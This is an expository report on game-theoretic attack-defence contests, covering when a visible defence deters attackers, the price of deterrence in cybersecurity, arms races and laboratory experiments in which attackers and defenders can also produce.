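A burglar can see the alarm box on a wall, and a government can read its neighbour's military budget. In both cases the defender spends first, the attacker sees how much, and the defender can't take the money back. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. They solve it by working out the attacker's best reply to every possible defence, then finding the defence that leaves the defender best off given those replies. The figures for the spending contests below are calculated here from the payoff rules.

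### What it costs to stop every attack

Start with the winner-take-all contest and an attacker with plenty of money. The defender has wealth 1 and visibly spends d. The attacker can win for certain by spending just over d, adjusted for the two sides' costs, and it takes the remaining 1 − d. With κ as the motive-to-cost ratio, the attack is worth making only if κ × (1 − d) is greater than d. The defender therefore stops every attack by spending

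d = κ/(1 + κ).

The defender is always better off spending this much, because it then keeps 1/(1 + κ), whereas it loses everything if it visibly spends less.

| κ | Visible defence that stops every attack | Defender keeps | Full-security level, hidden defence | Defender keeps on average, hidden defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 39% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% | 37% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 86% | 14% |
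| 4 | 80% | 20% | 98% | 2% |

Visible defence is cheaper than full security because an attacker that can see a defence of 50% cannot hope that the defender has spent little. When defence is hidden, that hope may lead an attacker to send a large force.

The more determined the attacker, the more the defender gains from making its defence visible. At κ = 4, the defender keeps about eleven times as much as it would with a hidden defence. The attacker breaks even on average either way. At κ = 1, with 100 units a side, fighting over a hidden defence destroys 63 units on average, while a visible defence uses up 50, and the defender keeps all 13 units saved.

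In the ten-unit contest, the attacker gains by beating a defence of 4 units but not by beating a defence of 5. A visible defence of 5 therefore stops the attack and leaves the defender with 5 units, compared with an average of 4 when the defence is hidden.

Making a defence visible adds nothing against a poor attacker. At κ = 1, a defender can match the entire budget of an attacker with a quarter of its wealth and still keep 75% of its own, whether or not the attacker sees the defence. Visibility hurts a defender who can't spend enough to deter the attacker. At κ = 1, a hidden defence of 40% holds 61% of the time against an equilibrium attacker, but a visible one always loses.

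### When luck helps decide the contest

Under the ratio rule, the attacker's best reply to a defence of y is the one derived earlier for the ratio contest. Substituting it into the defender's payoff, with the defender's wealth set to 1, gives

√(y(1 − y)/κ)

as long as the attacker attacks at all. Beyond the threshold already derived, κ/(1 + κ) of the defender's wealth, the attacker stays out and the defender keeps 1 − y.

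The expression under the root is largest when y is one half. If κ is 1, spending half its wealth is just enough for the defender to deter an attack, so it keeps the other half. If attack costs a quarter as much as defence, κ is 4 and the defender would have to spend 80% of its wealth to deter every attack, which would leave it with 20%. It does better to spend half and accept an attack that succeeds half the time, which leaves it with 25% on average.

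| κ | Best visible defence | Attacker wins | Defender ends with | Defender ends with, hidden defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | no attack | 80% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | no attack | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 24% |

Making the defence visible helps the defender much less here than when the higher spender always wins, and it hurts the attacker more. With 100 units to protect and κ = 4, visibility raises the defender's average result by less than one unit and cuts the attacker's profit from 23 to 12.5. The two sides together also waste more, because the defender spends 50 units when the defence is visible and 38 when it is hidden.

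The defender gains from visible spending only because it discourages the attacker. When spending is hidden and κ = 1, the defender spends 28 of its 100 units in equilibrium. One more unit, if visible, would reduce the attack by about half a unit. This effect does not occur in an ordinary ratio contest between two equal players for a fixed prize. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) notes that the order of moves changes the equilibrium of such contests only when there are at least three players.

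A defender may also prefer to accept attacks from a weak opponent. If κ is 1 and the attacker has a tenth of the defender's wealth, deterrence still takes half the defender's wealth, since even a poor attacker gains from a small attack on a lightly guarded prize. If the defender spends 23% instead, the attacker stakes everything it has and wins 30% of the time, leaving the defender with 54% of its wealth on average, compared with 50% under deterrence. The two plans are equally good when the attacker has one eighth of the defender's wealth, as in Chowdhury and Topolyan's example of 1 unit against 8, and below that the defender chooses not to deter even though it could.

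The spending needed to deter an attacker also depends on decisiveness, m. At κ = 1 the defender must spend half its wealth in both the ratio contest (m = 1) and the winner-take-all contest (m without limit), but only a third when m is 2. At m = 2 a small attack has little chance of winning, unlike in the ratio contest, and a larger one may still fail, unlike in the winner-take-all contest. If m is below 1, no defence deters every attack, because a small enough attack always gains more on average than the attacker spends on it.

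### Fortifications before weapons

Grossman and Kim's 1995 model applies this order of moves to an economy where either side may prey on the other. Two agents each divide their resources among production, fortifications and offensive weapons. They choose fortifications first, and each sees the other's before choosing how many weapons to have. The model weights attack by φ and defence by 1 − φ, so one unit of weapons counts for θ = φ/(1 − φ) units of fortification. Predation may also destroy a fraction β of what the predator seizes.

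By this report's own calculation for the ratio rule, an agent that moves a first unit from production to weapons gains θ(1 − β) times the other agent's property divided by the fortifications that protect it, and loses the one unit it could have produced. So neither agent gains by buying weapons if each agent's fortifications are at least θ(1 − β) times as large as the property they protect. This is the same as the visible-defence condition, with θ(1 − β) in place of κ.

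Both agents must also want to fortify that heavily. If they are equally rich, they want to when θ(1 − β) is at most 1. Above 1, an agent gains by fortifying less and tolerating some predation, so the nonaggressive equilibrium disappears.

Agents need fewer fortifications to maintain this peace if predation destroys part of what it takes. With θ = 1 and no destruction, each agent must put half its resources into fortifications. If predation ruins half of what it takes, a third is enough. The prospect of destruction therefore leaves both agents richer, even though none occurs. More effective weapons can cancel this benefit, since doubling θ raises the required share back to one half.

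When θ(1 − β) is 1, both agents' property is completely safe, but each has only half of what it started with. Full security is therefore a poor measure of prosperity, and Grossman and Kim describe the relation between the two as complex.

### The price of deterrence in cybersecurity

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, reach a similar threshold by a different route. Their model simplifies a Cold War one about weapons deployment, which dates from around 1951 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The defender's effort, z, lowers s, the chance that a single attempt breaches its system. The attacker sees s and decides how many independent attempts to make, so with y attempts its chance of at least one breach is

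1 − (1 − s)^y.

Each attempt costs the attacker c, and a breach is worth G to them. The attacker makes no attempts once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G) or below. Ebel and Mitra call the defender's effort needed to bring s down to this level the "price of deterrence".

In their main numerical example, a single attempt on the unprotected system succeeds 75% of the time, and defensive effort z cuts this to 0.75/(z + 1). A breach gives the attacker 10 and costs the defender 10, and each unit of effort costs either side 1. The rows below follow from their formulas.

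| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort | Chance of a breach | Defender's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 79% | 8.9 |
| 2.15 | 3.7 | 63% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 38% | 7.8 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 12% | 7.2 |
| 6.88 | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

As in the ratio contest, the attacker's effort at first rises with defence. It nearly doubles before it starts to fall, but every increase in defence lowers the chance of a breach. The attacker's effort always peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, of the most that the prize could justify.

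Ebel and Mitra compare this with the standard model of security spending, by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in which attackers don't respond to the defence. In that model, a defender should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss. For the system in the table, the best effort under that model is 1.7 (calculated for this report). An attacker who does respond would meet that effort with almost the heaviest attack possible, and the best effort against such an attacker is four times as large.

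Deterrence isn't always the right choice. Ebel and Mitra prove that the defender's best plan is always "all in", "some" or "none". If the defender's loss from a breach falls from 10 to 5 and nothing else changes, the best effort drops from 6.88 to zero. At a loss of 7.4, the three plans cost almost the same: 6.87 for no effort, 6.83 for an effort of about 1 and 6.88 for full deterrence. A small error in estimating the loss could therefore lead two sensible firms to opposite policies.

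In this model, unlike in the earlier contests, the prize does not shrink as the defender spends more. The model also assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Real intruders probably do learn, which would raise the amount a defender must spend to deter them.

### Bluffing, secrecy and misjudged attackers

Everything so far depends on the attacker believing that the defence it sees will stay in place. A defender who has prevented an attack by spending half its wealth would like the money back. It can't recover what it spent on a wall, but it can send soldiers home, and if the attacker suspects it will, the contest becomes one of hidden defence again.

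The defender doesn't have to make every detail public. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018), the attacker sees how often the defender protects a site but not whether a guard is there today. In an example calculated for this report, a single site is worth 10 to both sides and costs 4 to attack, and a full-time guard costs 5. If the attacker can't see the schedule, the site has a guard 60% of the time and the attacker attacks half the time, which costs the defender 5 on average. If the same schedule is public, the attacker gains nothing by attacking, and the defender pays only the 3 for the guard.

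If full-time cover costs 12, a hidden guard is not worth hiring and the attacker always attacks. Publicly committing to guard the site 60% of the time costs 7.2 and prevents a loss of 10. With a public schedule, the defender gives up only when full-time cover costs more than 16.7. Wu and Amin prove that, with many sites, the cost at which the defender gives up is always higher for visible defence than for hidden defence.

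They also point out that a little noise in what the attacker observes can eliminate the first mover's advantage. Suppose an attacker is sure that defenders always spend 5 units and knows its scouts sometimes make mistakes. It will treat a report of 3 units as a scouting error. A defender who understands this has no reason to spend more than 3, so the attacker can't remain sure that defenders spend 5.

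An attacker's honest mistake about the size of the defence does less harm. In the ten-unit contest, an attacker that mistakes a defence of 5 for 4 sends 5 units, ties and loses. Under the ratio rule with κ = 1, an attacker that mistakes a defence of 50 for 40 sends 9 units and wins 15% of the time, so the defender ends with 42 on average instead of 50.

Some defences lose their value when revealed. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) starts from the fact that revealing a cyber weapon usually lets the other side fix the flaw it exploits. The defender in the model can only make claims, which it can make freely and nobody can check. There is no equilibrium in which it always tells the truth, because if attackers believed claims of strength, weak defenders would make them too. But partly informative claims are possible in equilibrium, and in some cases they reduce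 attacks. In other cases the defender gains by drawing more attacks, partly because it then retaliates less often against an innocent party. The capability in the model is mainly for retaliation, so the results apply to denial only by analogy.

Spending is harder to fake than talk, and it may reveal the defender's willingness to fight as well as the strength of the defence. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), the defender knows how much it values the prize and the challenger doesn't. The defender can burn money or stake its reputation on fighting, and the challenger sees this before choosing whether to attack. Here spending deters by showing that the defender would fight, even if it doesn't strengthen the defence.

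Kanniainen (2018), in *Defence Commitment and Deterrence in the Theory of War*, studies an army whose soldiers fight harder the more they care about their children's survival. If the attacker knows how much they care, exactly one size of army is enough to deter it. If the attacker doesn't know, a strongly motivated country may build a larger army than it needs, while a less motivated one gets by with a smaller army because the attacker can't tell how motivated it is. In other cases the size of the army reveals how motivated the country is, and some wars happen. Kanniainen also finds that the best defence policy does not always deter the attacker.

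Deterrence may also work on the attacker's soldiers rather than its leaders. In *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026), all the attacking troops desert if they think their chance of capture is above some threshold. If the threshold is low enough, the defender can force desertion whatever the attacker does, and if it is high enough, the attacker can ignore the risk of desertion. For thresholds in between, there may be no equilibrium.

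In the winner-take-all contest, the defender's most damaging mistake is to misjudge how determined the attacker is. Suppose the defender has 100 units and thinks κ is equally likely to be 1 (an ordinary attacker) or 4 (a determined one). Spending 80 stops either attacker and leaves 20. Spending 50 stops only the ordinary attacker, so the defender ends up with either 50 or nothing, an average of 25. Spending 50 is therefore better on average, even though it fails half the time, and it stays better as long as the chance of an ordinary attacker is above 40%. If the defender knew which attacker was coming, its average would rise to 35.

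The laboratory evidence suggests a similar danger. The earlier calculation could explain how much people spend on defence only if attackers valued winning at 4.2 units beyond the money. A visible defence of 5 units would not stop such an attacker. The defender would need to spend 7, which would leave it with 3.

Under the ratio rule, the same ignorance does not hurt the defender. The defender's best choice is to spend half its wealth for every κ of 1 or more, so a defender unsure whether κ is 1 or 4 spends what it would if it knew.

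### Experiments in which one player moves first

*Contests with sequential moves* describes experiments on sequential contests as scarce. One of the main studies is Fonseca's *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (2007), which had 120 participants at Royal Holloway in London. Pairs competed under the ratio rule for a prize of 200 units, and each player had 300 units to spend. Each person played 30 rounds against changing opponents. In half the sessions both players bid at the same time, and in the other half one player bid first and the other saw that bid before responding.

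Fonseca also varied how much each player's spending counted. In theory, a first mover can profitably deter the other player from bidding only if each unit it spends counts at least twice as much as the other player's. In the unequal sessions, each unit counted 7/3 times as much, and the first mover should have bid 86, to which the other player's best reply is zero.

In the last ten rounds these stronger first movers bid 64 on average. The best reply to 64 is a bid of about 23, so a typical first mover did not bid enough to make staying out the best reply. Even so, in 66 of the 150 pairings (44%, although the article gives 39%) the first mover bid between 60 and 100 and the second mover stayed out or nearly so. Many other second movers bid very large amounts, and second movers lost an average of 17 units a round by deviating from the best reply.

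Moving first helped little by itself. Strong players earned an expected 83 units a round when they moved first and 74 when both players moved at the same time, a difference that was only marginally significant. Theory predicted 114 and 98. Between equally strong players, the first mover gained nothing, as theory predicts, and both sides overbid.

Fonseca also reports an earlier experiment by Joachim Weimann and colleagues with a very decisive contest (m = 8). In such a contest the first mover should bid enough to keep the other player out, which takes about 69% of the prize by the method used above. In practice, first movers bid either very high or very low. Second movers who faced a high bid sometimes stayed out and sometimes bid so much that both players could expect to lose money. Those who bid this much resemble the determined attacker, since they fought on when they could expect to do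 better by staying out.

In these experiments the first mover doesn't own the prize, and its spending doesn't shrink the prize. Anderton and Carter (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, came closer to a contest with those features by testing a later model by Grossman and Kim, with a predator and a prey. The model predicts no predation when offence is weak, full predation when it is stronger and only partial predation when it is stronger still.

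The ratio contest produces the same order. If the attacker has a tenth of the defender's wealth, the defender prefers to keep the attacker out when κ is below two thirds. For κ between two thirds and about 14, the attacker stakes everything. Above that, its weapons are so effective that it needs only part of its money.

Over eight rounds, Anderton and Carter's players moved clearly towards the predicted outcomes, mostly in the first few rounds. This is the most encouraging evidence that people respond to visible defence as the theory predicts, and it suggests they need some practice first.

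### Deterrence that must be paid for every year

Walls need repair and armies need wages, so a defender who deters an attack this year must pay again next year. Grossman, in a later paper on territorial disputes, lists the decay of fortifications among the factors that determine whether a peaceful settlement can last. *Predation and Accumulation* includes a similar recurring expense in a model of economic growth, where each generation of a richer family and of a potential predator must choose its fortifications or weapons again.

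In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) models two states that add to their arms until a "break out", a sudden build-up followed by an attack, no longer gives enough of an advantage. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) adds that arms also help a state get its way in other disputes. He identifies a feedback in which arming to deter makes peace less valuable to the state that arms, and so makes war more tempting, even when neither state is uncertain about the other.

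Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extend that model to show what happens as attack gets easier. Each of two states has resources of 1 per period and spends an amount *a* on arms. In peace, they split some disputed issues. A war eliminates the loser. The winner gets all the issues and the loser's territory, pays the costs of the war and never needs to arm again.

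A numerical version shows where peace breaks down. The numbers and the contest rule are chosen here for illustration:

- The issues are worth 0.2 a period.
- The loser's territory is worth 0.5 a period to the winner.
- The war costs the winner 0.5 a period.
- Next period counts for 90% as much as this one.

Peace is then worth 11 − 10a to each state, because a state that keeps the peace pays for its arms for ever. Winning a war is worth 10.5. A state that breaks out by spending x wins with probability mx/(mx + a), where m now measures the advantage of attacking. The table shows the smallest level of arms, the same for both states, at which neither gains by breaking out.

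| Advantage of attack (m) | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Arms needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.2% of resources |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 1.9 | 66% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 4.8% |
| above 2 | above 67% | no level is enough |

As m rises, the burden of deterrence grows slowly, then steeply, until deterrence fails. At m = 2, only one level of arms keeps the peace. If both states spend 2%, a break-out is too easy. If both spend 10%, peace is so expensive that a state would rather risk a war that ends the need for arms. Above m = 2, no level of spending avoids both dangers.

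Bressler and colleagues prove the general pattern that the only equilibrium switches from peace to war as attack gets easier. Before the switch, easier attack makes the states poorer because they must buy more arms.

More surprisingly, they find that welfare can rise again after the switch. When attack has a large advantage, extra arms matter less than striking first, so states arm less for war, and wars are shorter and more decisive. Their examples are China's Warring States and Japan, where a century of fighting between warlords ended once new methods of war made it possible to conquer and hold large areas.

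How likely this is depends on how much the states would spend on arms if they stayed at peace. For very patient states in their basic model, war leaves the two better off on average only if arms take up a share of resources greater than (1 + c − ℓ)/2, where c is the cost of war per period and ℓ is the value of the loser's territory, both as shares of one state's resources. In the example above that threshold is 50%, about ten times the heaviest burden in the table. The case for war is stronger when the war costs little and conquered land is almost as valuable to the conqueror as its own. The average counts an eliminated state's payoff as zero and leaves out what happens to its people.

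Trade can also affect whether a country attacks. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that can trade only if they settle their dispute peacefully. If they fight, the winner saves on future arms spending and keeps its gains permanently, but both countries lose the trade. A settlement preserves trade, but it has to hold up when the countries renegotiate under threat.

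Leaders also have to guess where the threshold is. Bressler and colleagues note that leaders have often overestimated how effective attack is, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941. In the numerical example, two states with arms of 1.6% are safe if m is really 1.5, but if one of them believes that m is 2, it attacks.

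## When peaceful work competes with attack

An attacker that can also earn by working has to weigh the spoils against the earnings it gives up by fighting. A defender that can earn has more to lose and less money free for defence. Production can therefore make a contest calmer or more violent, and a one-unit difference in the cost of working sometimes determines which.

### The production option

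Reddmann and colleagues add production to the hidden winner-take-all contest. Each player divides the endowment E between fighting and production without seeing the other's choice. A player receives a reward of k for putting at least T into production, and no reward otherwise. A winning attacker takes the defender's reward and everything else the defender has left.

Suppose E = 20, T = 9 and k = 28. If neither side fights, each ends with 20 − 9 + 28 = 39. If the attacker spends 4 and the defender spends 3, both can still produce, so the attacker has 35 of its own and takes the defender's 36. But a player who spends 12 on fighting has 8 left, one unit too few to produce.

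A player can therefore spend up to 11 units (E − T) on fighting and still collect the reward, which leaves it with 28. Spending a twelfth unit reduces that by 20, because the player loses both the unit and the profit of 19 from production. This sudden drop explains most of what follows. Chowdhury and Topolyan's model has no such drop because it has no fixed cost of starting work.

The equilibrium figures for this game are calculated here from the payoff rules, in whole units and with E = 20 unless stated otherwise.

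### Work that both sides can afford beside full security

If production costs little and returns a modest amount, it doesn't interfere with fighting. A player who produces has E + k − T to spend or lose. The argument from the contest without production still holds with this larger amount in place of E, so full security costs 63% of E + k − T. The defender can spend that much and still produce if k is at most about 0.58 × (E − T).

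With T = 2, this means a reward of up to about 10. At k = 8, each player has 26 units at stake instead of 20. Average attack spending rises from 5.0 units to 6.7 and average defence from 7.0 to 9.3, roughly in proportion to the players' greater wealth. Attacks occur in 62% of contests, compared with 60% without production, and the attacker wins 35% instead of 33%.

Bruner and Oxoby, in *Appropriation Through Conflict*, describe a similar result from Hirshleifer's work. A higher return on production strengthens both the incentive to produce and the incentive to seize what others have produced, and the two effects can cancel out.

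### Work that limits both sides' fighting budgets

With T = 9 and k = 28, full security by the same formula would take almost 25 units, more than either player has. The most a producing player can spend on fighting is 11, so a defence of 11 stops every attacker who also wants to produce. A defender who spends 11 is certain to end with 28.

Both mixes follow from indifference conditions. An attacker who beats a defence of d gets 39 − d. The defender must choose each defence d from 0 to 10 with probability 1/(39 − d) to make the attacker indifferent to spending one more unit. These probabilities total 33%, and the defender spends 11 the other 67% of the time.

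The attacker's mix must leave the defender with an average of 28 at every level of defence, so the chance that the attack is no larger than d is 28/(39 − d). At d = 0 this chance is 72%, so the attacker attacks only 28% of the time. Most of these attacks meet a heavy defence, and the attacker wins 5% of contests.

The attacker could also give up production, spend 12 and beat every defence. It would keep 8 and take 29.9 on average, for a total of 37.9. It gets 39 if it keeps producing and leaves the defender alone, so it doesn't switch.

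### Work that the attacker abandons

If T rises by one unit, to 10, each player can spend 10 on fighting and still produce, and peace leaves each with 38. If the defender used the same kind of mix as before, it would spend 10 units 70% of the time. An attacker who gave up production and spent 11 would then keep 9 and take 29.6 on average. Its total of 38.6 is more than the 38 it gets from peace, so it would attack every time.

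The defender's only response is to spend 11 occasionally, which forfeits its own reward and leaves it with 9. It is willing to do so only if its other choices also average 9. An undefended 38 averages 9 only if it survives 24% of the time, so the attacker must attack 76% of the time.

In this equilibrium, the defender spends 10 units in 68% of contests and 11 in 2%. The attacker spends 11 in 68% of contests and wins 68% of all contests. The next table shows how the outcome changes with T when the reward stays at 28.

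| Fixed cost of production, T | Attacks come | Average attack | Average defence | Attacker wins | Attacker ends with | Defender ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No production option | 60% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 33% | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 39% | 4.3 | 13.7 | 11% | 46 | 28 |
| 5 | 35% | 3.2 | 11.8 | 8% | 43 | 28 |
| 9 | 28% | 1.9 | 9.1 | 5% | 39 | 28 |
| 10 | 76% | 8.0 | 8.4 | 68% | 38 | 9 |
| 13 | 71% | 5.7 | 6.5 | 54% | 35 | 10 |
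| 17 | 68% | 4.1 | 4.6 | 45% | 31 | 10 |

Between T = 2 and T = 9, costlier production makes the contest calmer because it ties up more of the attacker's money. The defender still averages 28 across this range, because it can always pay T, spend the rest on defence and keep the reward.

Between 9 and 10, average defence barely changes (9.1 against 8.4 units), yet the defender's average result falls from 28 to 9. The attacker is no greedier or better armed than before, and its average result falls by only one unit. Part of the combined loss is waste, because the attacker now gives up production in two contests out of three.

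### Where the switch comes

The general condition takes a few lines to derive if money is divisible and E is 1, so that T and k are shares of the endowment. As long as the attacker stays at work, the defender spreads its probability over defences d from 0 to 1 − T with density 1/(1 + k − T − d). The total probability of these defences is ln((1 + k − T)/k), and the remaining probability falls on a defence of 1 − T.

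An attacker who abandons production and spends just over 1 − T wins for certain and has T of its endowment left. Against the spread-out defences, it takes 1 − T on average. Against a defence of exactly 1 − T, it takes k. Its average total is therefore

1 + k − k × ln((1 + k − T)/k).

Peace brings 1 + k − T. The attacker abandons production when

T > k × ln((1 + k − T)/k).

When k = 1.4 (28 units, where 20 units equal 1), the two sides are equal at T = 0.458 (9.16 units). At that point the defender's average result drops from k to T.

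The attacker starts to abandon production some of the time once the cost passes a threshold, which is always between 37% and 50% of the endowment. The threshold is 37% if the reward barely covers the cost, 44% if the reward equals the endowment, and close to 50% if the reward is enormous. When the cost is within this range, a larger reward for both sides helps to keep the attacker producing, even though it also gives the attacker more to steal.

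Real players would switch less abruptly at the threshold. An attacker who makes occasional mistakes, or misjudges how often defenders spend heavily, would sometimes abandon work below it and sometimes keep working above it. The formula shows where to expect a large change, but only players who calculate exactly would make the full jump there.

Visible defence moves the line between peace and attack to half the endowment, whatever the reward. At T = 10, an attacker that sees a defence of 10 must spend 11 to beat it and give up production, which leaves it with 9 + 28 = 37, one less than peace. It therefore stays at work and the defender keeps 28, compared with 9 when its defence is hidden. At T = 11, a producing defender can spend at most 9, and an attacker who beats that ends with 38, one more than from peace. Showing the defence makes a much bigger difference to a defender just below the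 line than to one far from it.

### When only one side can produce

Méder and colleagues also analyse contests in which only one player can produce. Attackers are exceptionally aggressive when only the defender has a low-cost, high-reward production option. They hold back most when only they have a production option, and it has a high cost and a high reward.

The payoff rules explain the second result, which looks odd because one would expect cheap work to be the better distraction from attack. The reward is again 28 in every case with production.

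| Who can produce | T | Attacks come | Average attack | Attacker wins | Defender ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 60% | 5.0 | 33% | 8 |
| Attacker only | 2 | 60% | 5.0 | 33% | 8 |
| Attacker only | 16 | 20% | 0.5 | 3% | 16 |
| Defender only | 2 | 98% | 18.5 | 51% | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 39% | 4.3 | 11% | 28 |

When production costs 2 units, the attacker can produce and still afford the heaviest attack it would ever want to make, which is 12 units. It earns the extra income of 26 whether or not it attacks, so it behaves exactly as it would without the option to produce. When production costs 16, the attacker can spend only 4 units on fighting if it also produces. A heavier attack would mean giving up a profit of 12, which is not worthwhile against a defender who has only its own endowment.

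Making potential attackers richer does not necessarily buy peace. In the table, an attacker who earns 26 extra units on the side is as dangerous as one with no income, while an attacker who earns 12 from work that takes up most of its money is almost harmless.

The outlook is worse for a defender with 46 units to protect when its attacker has no alternative to attacking. The attacker then spends 19 of its 20 units in almost every contest. The defender can hold out only by spending 19 units itself, which leaves nothing for production and a single unit at the end. It would end with 8 units on average if it could publicly give up the option to produce. But that promise is worthless if nobody can observe whether the defender keeps it, because a defender who expects the lighter attacks that follow would do better to produce in secret.

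Giving the attacker the same cheap option raises the defender's result from 1 to 28. A defender with a rich business and a poor neighbour would therefore gain a great deal if the neighbour had a business too, provided it was profitable enough, and close enough in kind, that an all-out attack would mean abandoning it.

### Does easy work lower attack?

Reddmann and colleagues conclude that attackers invest less in predation when production is easy for both sides. They call production easy if a player can still pay T after buying full security, and expensive otherwise. The payoff rules only partly support their conclusion.

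When the reward is large compared with what is left after paying T, as in the rows for 2, 5 and 9 in the first table, attackers spend less and attack less often than they would without production. When the reward is modest, all spending scales with E + k − T, so attackers' spending rises in proportion to everyone's wealth. At T = 2, the reward has to reach 23 units before average attack spending falls below its level in a contest without production. Both situations are easy under the chapter's definition.

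The chapter is also inconsistent about defence. According to its abstract, players will invest less in both attack and defence when production is easy, but according to its main text, defenders will invest more. The payoff rules support the main text. At k = 28 and T = 2, defenders spend 13.7 units, almost twice as much as without production, because they have a larger fortune to guard. This heavy spending is part of the reason so few attacks succeed.

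The other half of the theory holds up. Expensive production makes attackers bolder, and a defender who can't afford both work and security ends up far poorer than one who can.

### The Leiden experiment

Reddmann and colleagues tested the effect of production with 242 people at Leiden University. They randomly assigned 62 pairs to the plain contest and 59 pairs to the contest with production. Each pair stayed together for 60 rounds, and after each round both players saw all of the other's choices. Players had 20 units a round, and the reward was 30.

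Production cost either 9 or 17 units in each round, with equal probability, and players chose how much to pay without knowing which. Paying 9 therefore earned the reward half the time, while paying 17 always earned it. Players who never fought did best by paying 17, which left them with 33 units.

The next table compares the players' behaviour with the chapter's equilibrium benchmarks. The production benchmarks account for the random cost, so they can't be calculated from the formulas for a known T. The observed figures are derived from the chapter's regression estimates.

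| Average per round | Plain contest, equilibrium | Plain contest, observed | With production, equilibrium | With production, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack spending | 5.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Defence spending | 7.0 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Rounds with an attack | 60% | 69% | 67% | 61% |
| Attacker's spending on production | none | none | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Defender's spending on production | none | none | 12.7 | 11.8 |
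| Attacker's earnings | 20.0 | 15.8 | 33.5 | 29.9 |
| Defender's earnings | 8.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 14.5 |

Adding production to the contest cut each side's spending on conflict by more than 3 units. Most of this was a fall in the overspending usual in such contests, since the equilibrium predicts almost no change in attack spending. Both sides spent well above the equilibrium in the plain contest and slightly below it when production was added, though chance could explain the small shortfalls.

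Judged by how often attackers succeed, the usual measure of a defence, defenders were no safer with production. Attackers won 30% of contests without production and 27% with it, a difference well within chance. Both sides spent less with production, by almost exactly the same amount.

Both sides earned nearly twice as much with the production option, though. Defenders' earnings rose from 7.5 units to 14.5, and attackers' from 15.8 to 29.9. Reddmann and colleagues emphasise that inequality grew, and the gap between the two roles did widen, from 8 units to 15. But attackers earned slightly more than twice as much as defenders in both versions. Whether the production option made the contest less fair depends on whether one judges by the gap or the ratio.

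Attackers collected the reward in 68% of rounds and defenders in 59%. In equilibrium, defenders would put more into production than attackers, but the players did the opposite. This may be because defenders moved spending from production to defence after heavier attacks. For each extra unit an attacker spent on fighting, the defender spent about 0.3 more on defence and about 0.3 less on production in the next round. Attackers who could also produce did not respond measurably to what the defender had done.

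One prediction fared worse than the chapter suggests. Reddmann and colleagues expected production to make attacks smaller but more frequent. Attacks did become smaller, with conflict spending across both roles falling from 54% of the endowment to 38%. But the share of rounds in which attackers struck fell slightly, from 69% to 61%, where the equilibrium predicts a rise. This fall in frequency was not statistically significant.

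The experiment also can't show whether behaviour switches between easy and expensive production. Every pair with a production option faced the same random mixture of the two costs, and players couldn't respond to a cost they didn't know. A test would need some pairs to face a known cost of 9 and others a known cost of 10 or more. The gap would probably need to be wider than one for the switch to be detectable despite players' mistakes.

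### Gifts and unreliable earnings

*Peaceful Alternatives to Asymmetric Conflict* (Reddmann, 2024), the thesis that contains this experiment, describes two other experiments that help explain what kind of alternative restrains an attacker.

In one experiment, defenders could give the attacker some of their endowment before the contest, perhaps in the hope of appeasing them. Both sides spent less on conflict when transfers were possible. But in rounds where defenders gave something, they also cut their defence, while attackers did not significantly cut their attacks, so attackers won more often. In a follow-up, attackers used small gifts to pay for larger attacks. Like the cheap production in the table above, which left the attacker's behaviour unchanged, a gift provides income that doesn't compete with attack. It also reduces the defender's budget.

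The other experiment set three attackers against three defenders for 80 rounds. Besides fighting, members of each group could contribute to a joint project. Each unit contributed returned 1.5 units to every member in some rounds, and either 0.5 or 2.5 with equal chances in others, so the average return was the same. When their own project was unpredictable, attackers contributed less to it and spent more on attack, even though the extra attacks mostly failed and left them poorer. They also attacked more when the defenders' project was predictable. If people dislike risk, they value an unreliable income at less than its average, so this fits the idea that attackers compare the two ways of earning. It also suggests that the average return on peaceful work isn't enough to predict how well it will deter attackers.

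Reddmann noticed that overspending on conflict disappeared whenever players had a peaceful alternative, and suggests this may be because people care about doing better than their opponent as well as about their own earnings. In a plain contest they can get ahead only by fighting, but when production is possible, attackers can get ahead by working. This would fit the wider earnings gap, but none of these experiments measured this motive directly.

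### Predators who can see the defence

The attackers in Leiden had to guess at the defence, but those in Carter and Anderton's experiment could see it and could also earn peacefully. *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation* (Carter and Anderton, 2001) is the final version of the experiment, which they first reported in 1997. According to Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, players took turns in the two roles and met each opponent once. The defender first divided its endowment between production and defence. The attacker saw this choice and then divided its own endowment between production and predation.

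With practice, the players followed the predicted path from no predation to full and then partial predation as weapons improved. At the full predation stage, attackers stop working altogether. In the working paper, Anderton and Carter suggested that standard game theory may suit the study of conflict particularly well. Plain contests with hidden defence support a less optimistic view.

In this experiment, attackers stop working because weapons improve, not because production becomes costlier. The result shows that people will abandon work when the payoffs favour predation, but not that a small rise in the cost of work could have the same effect.

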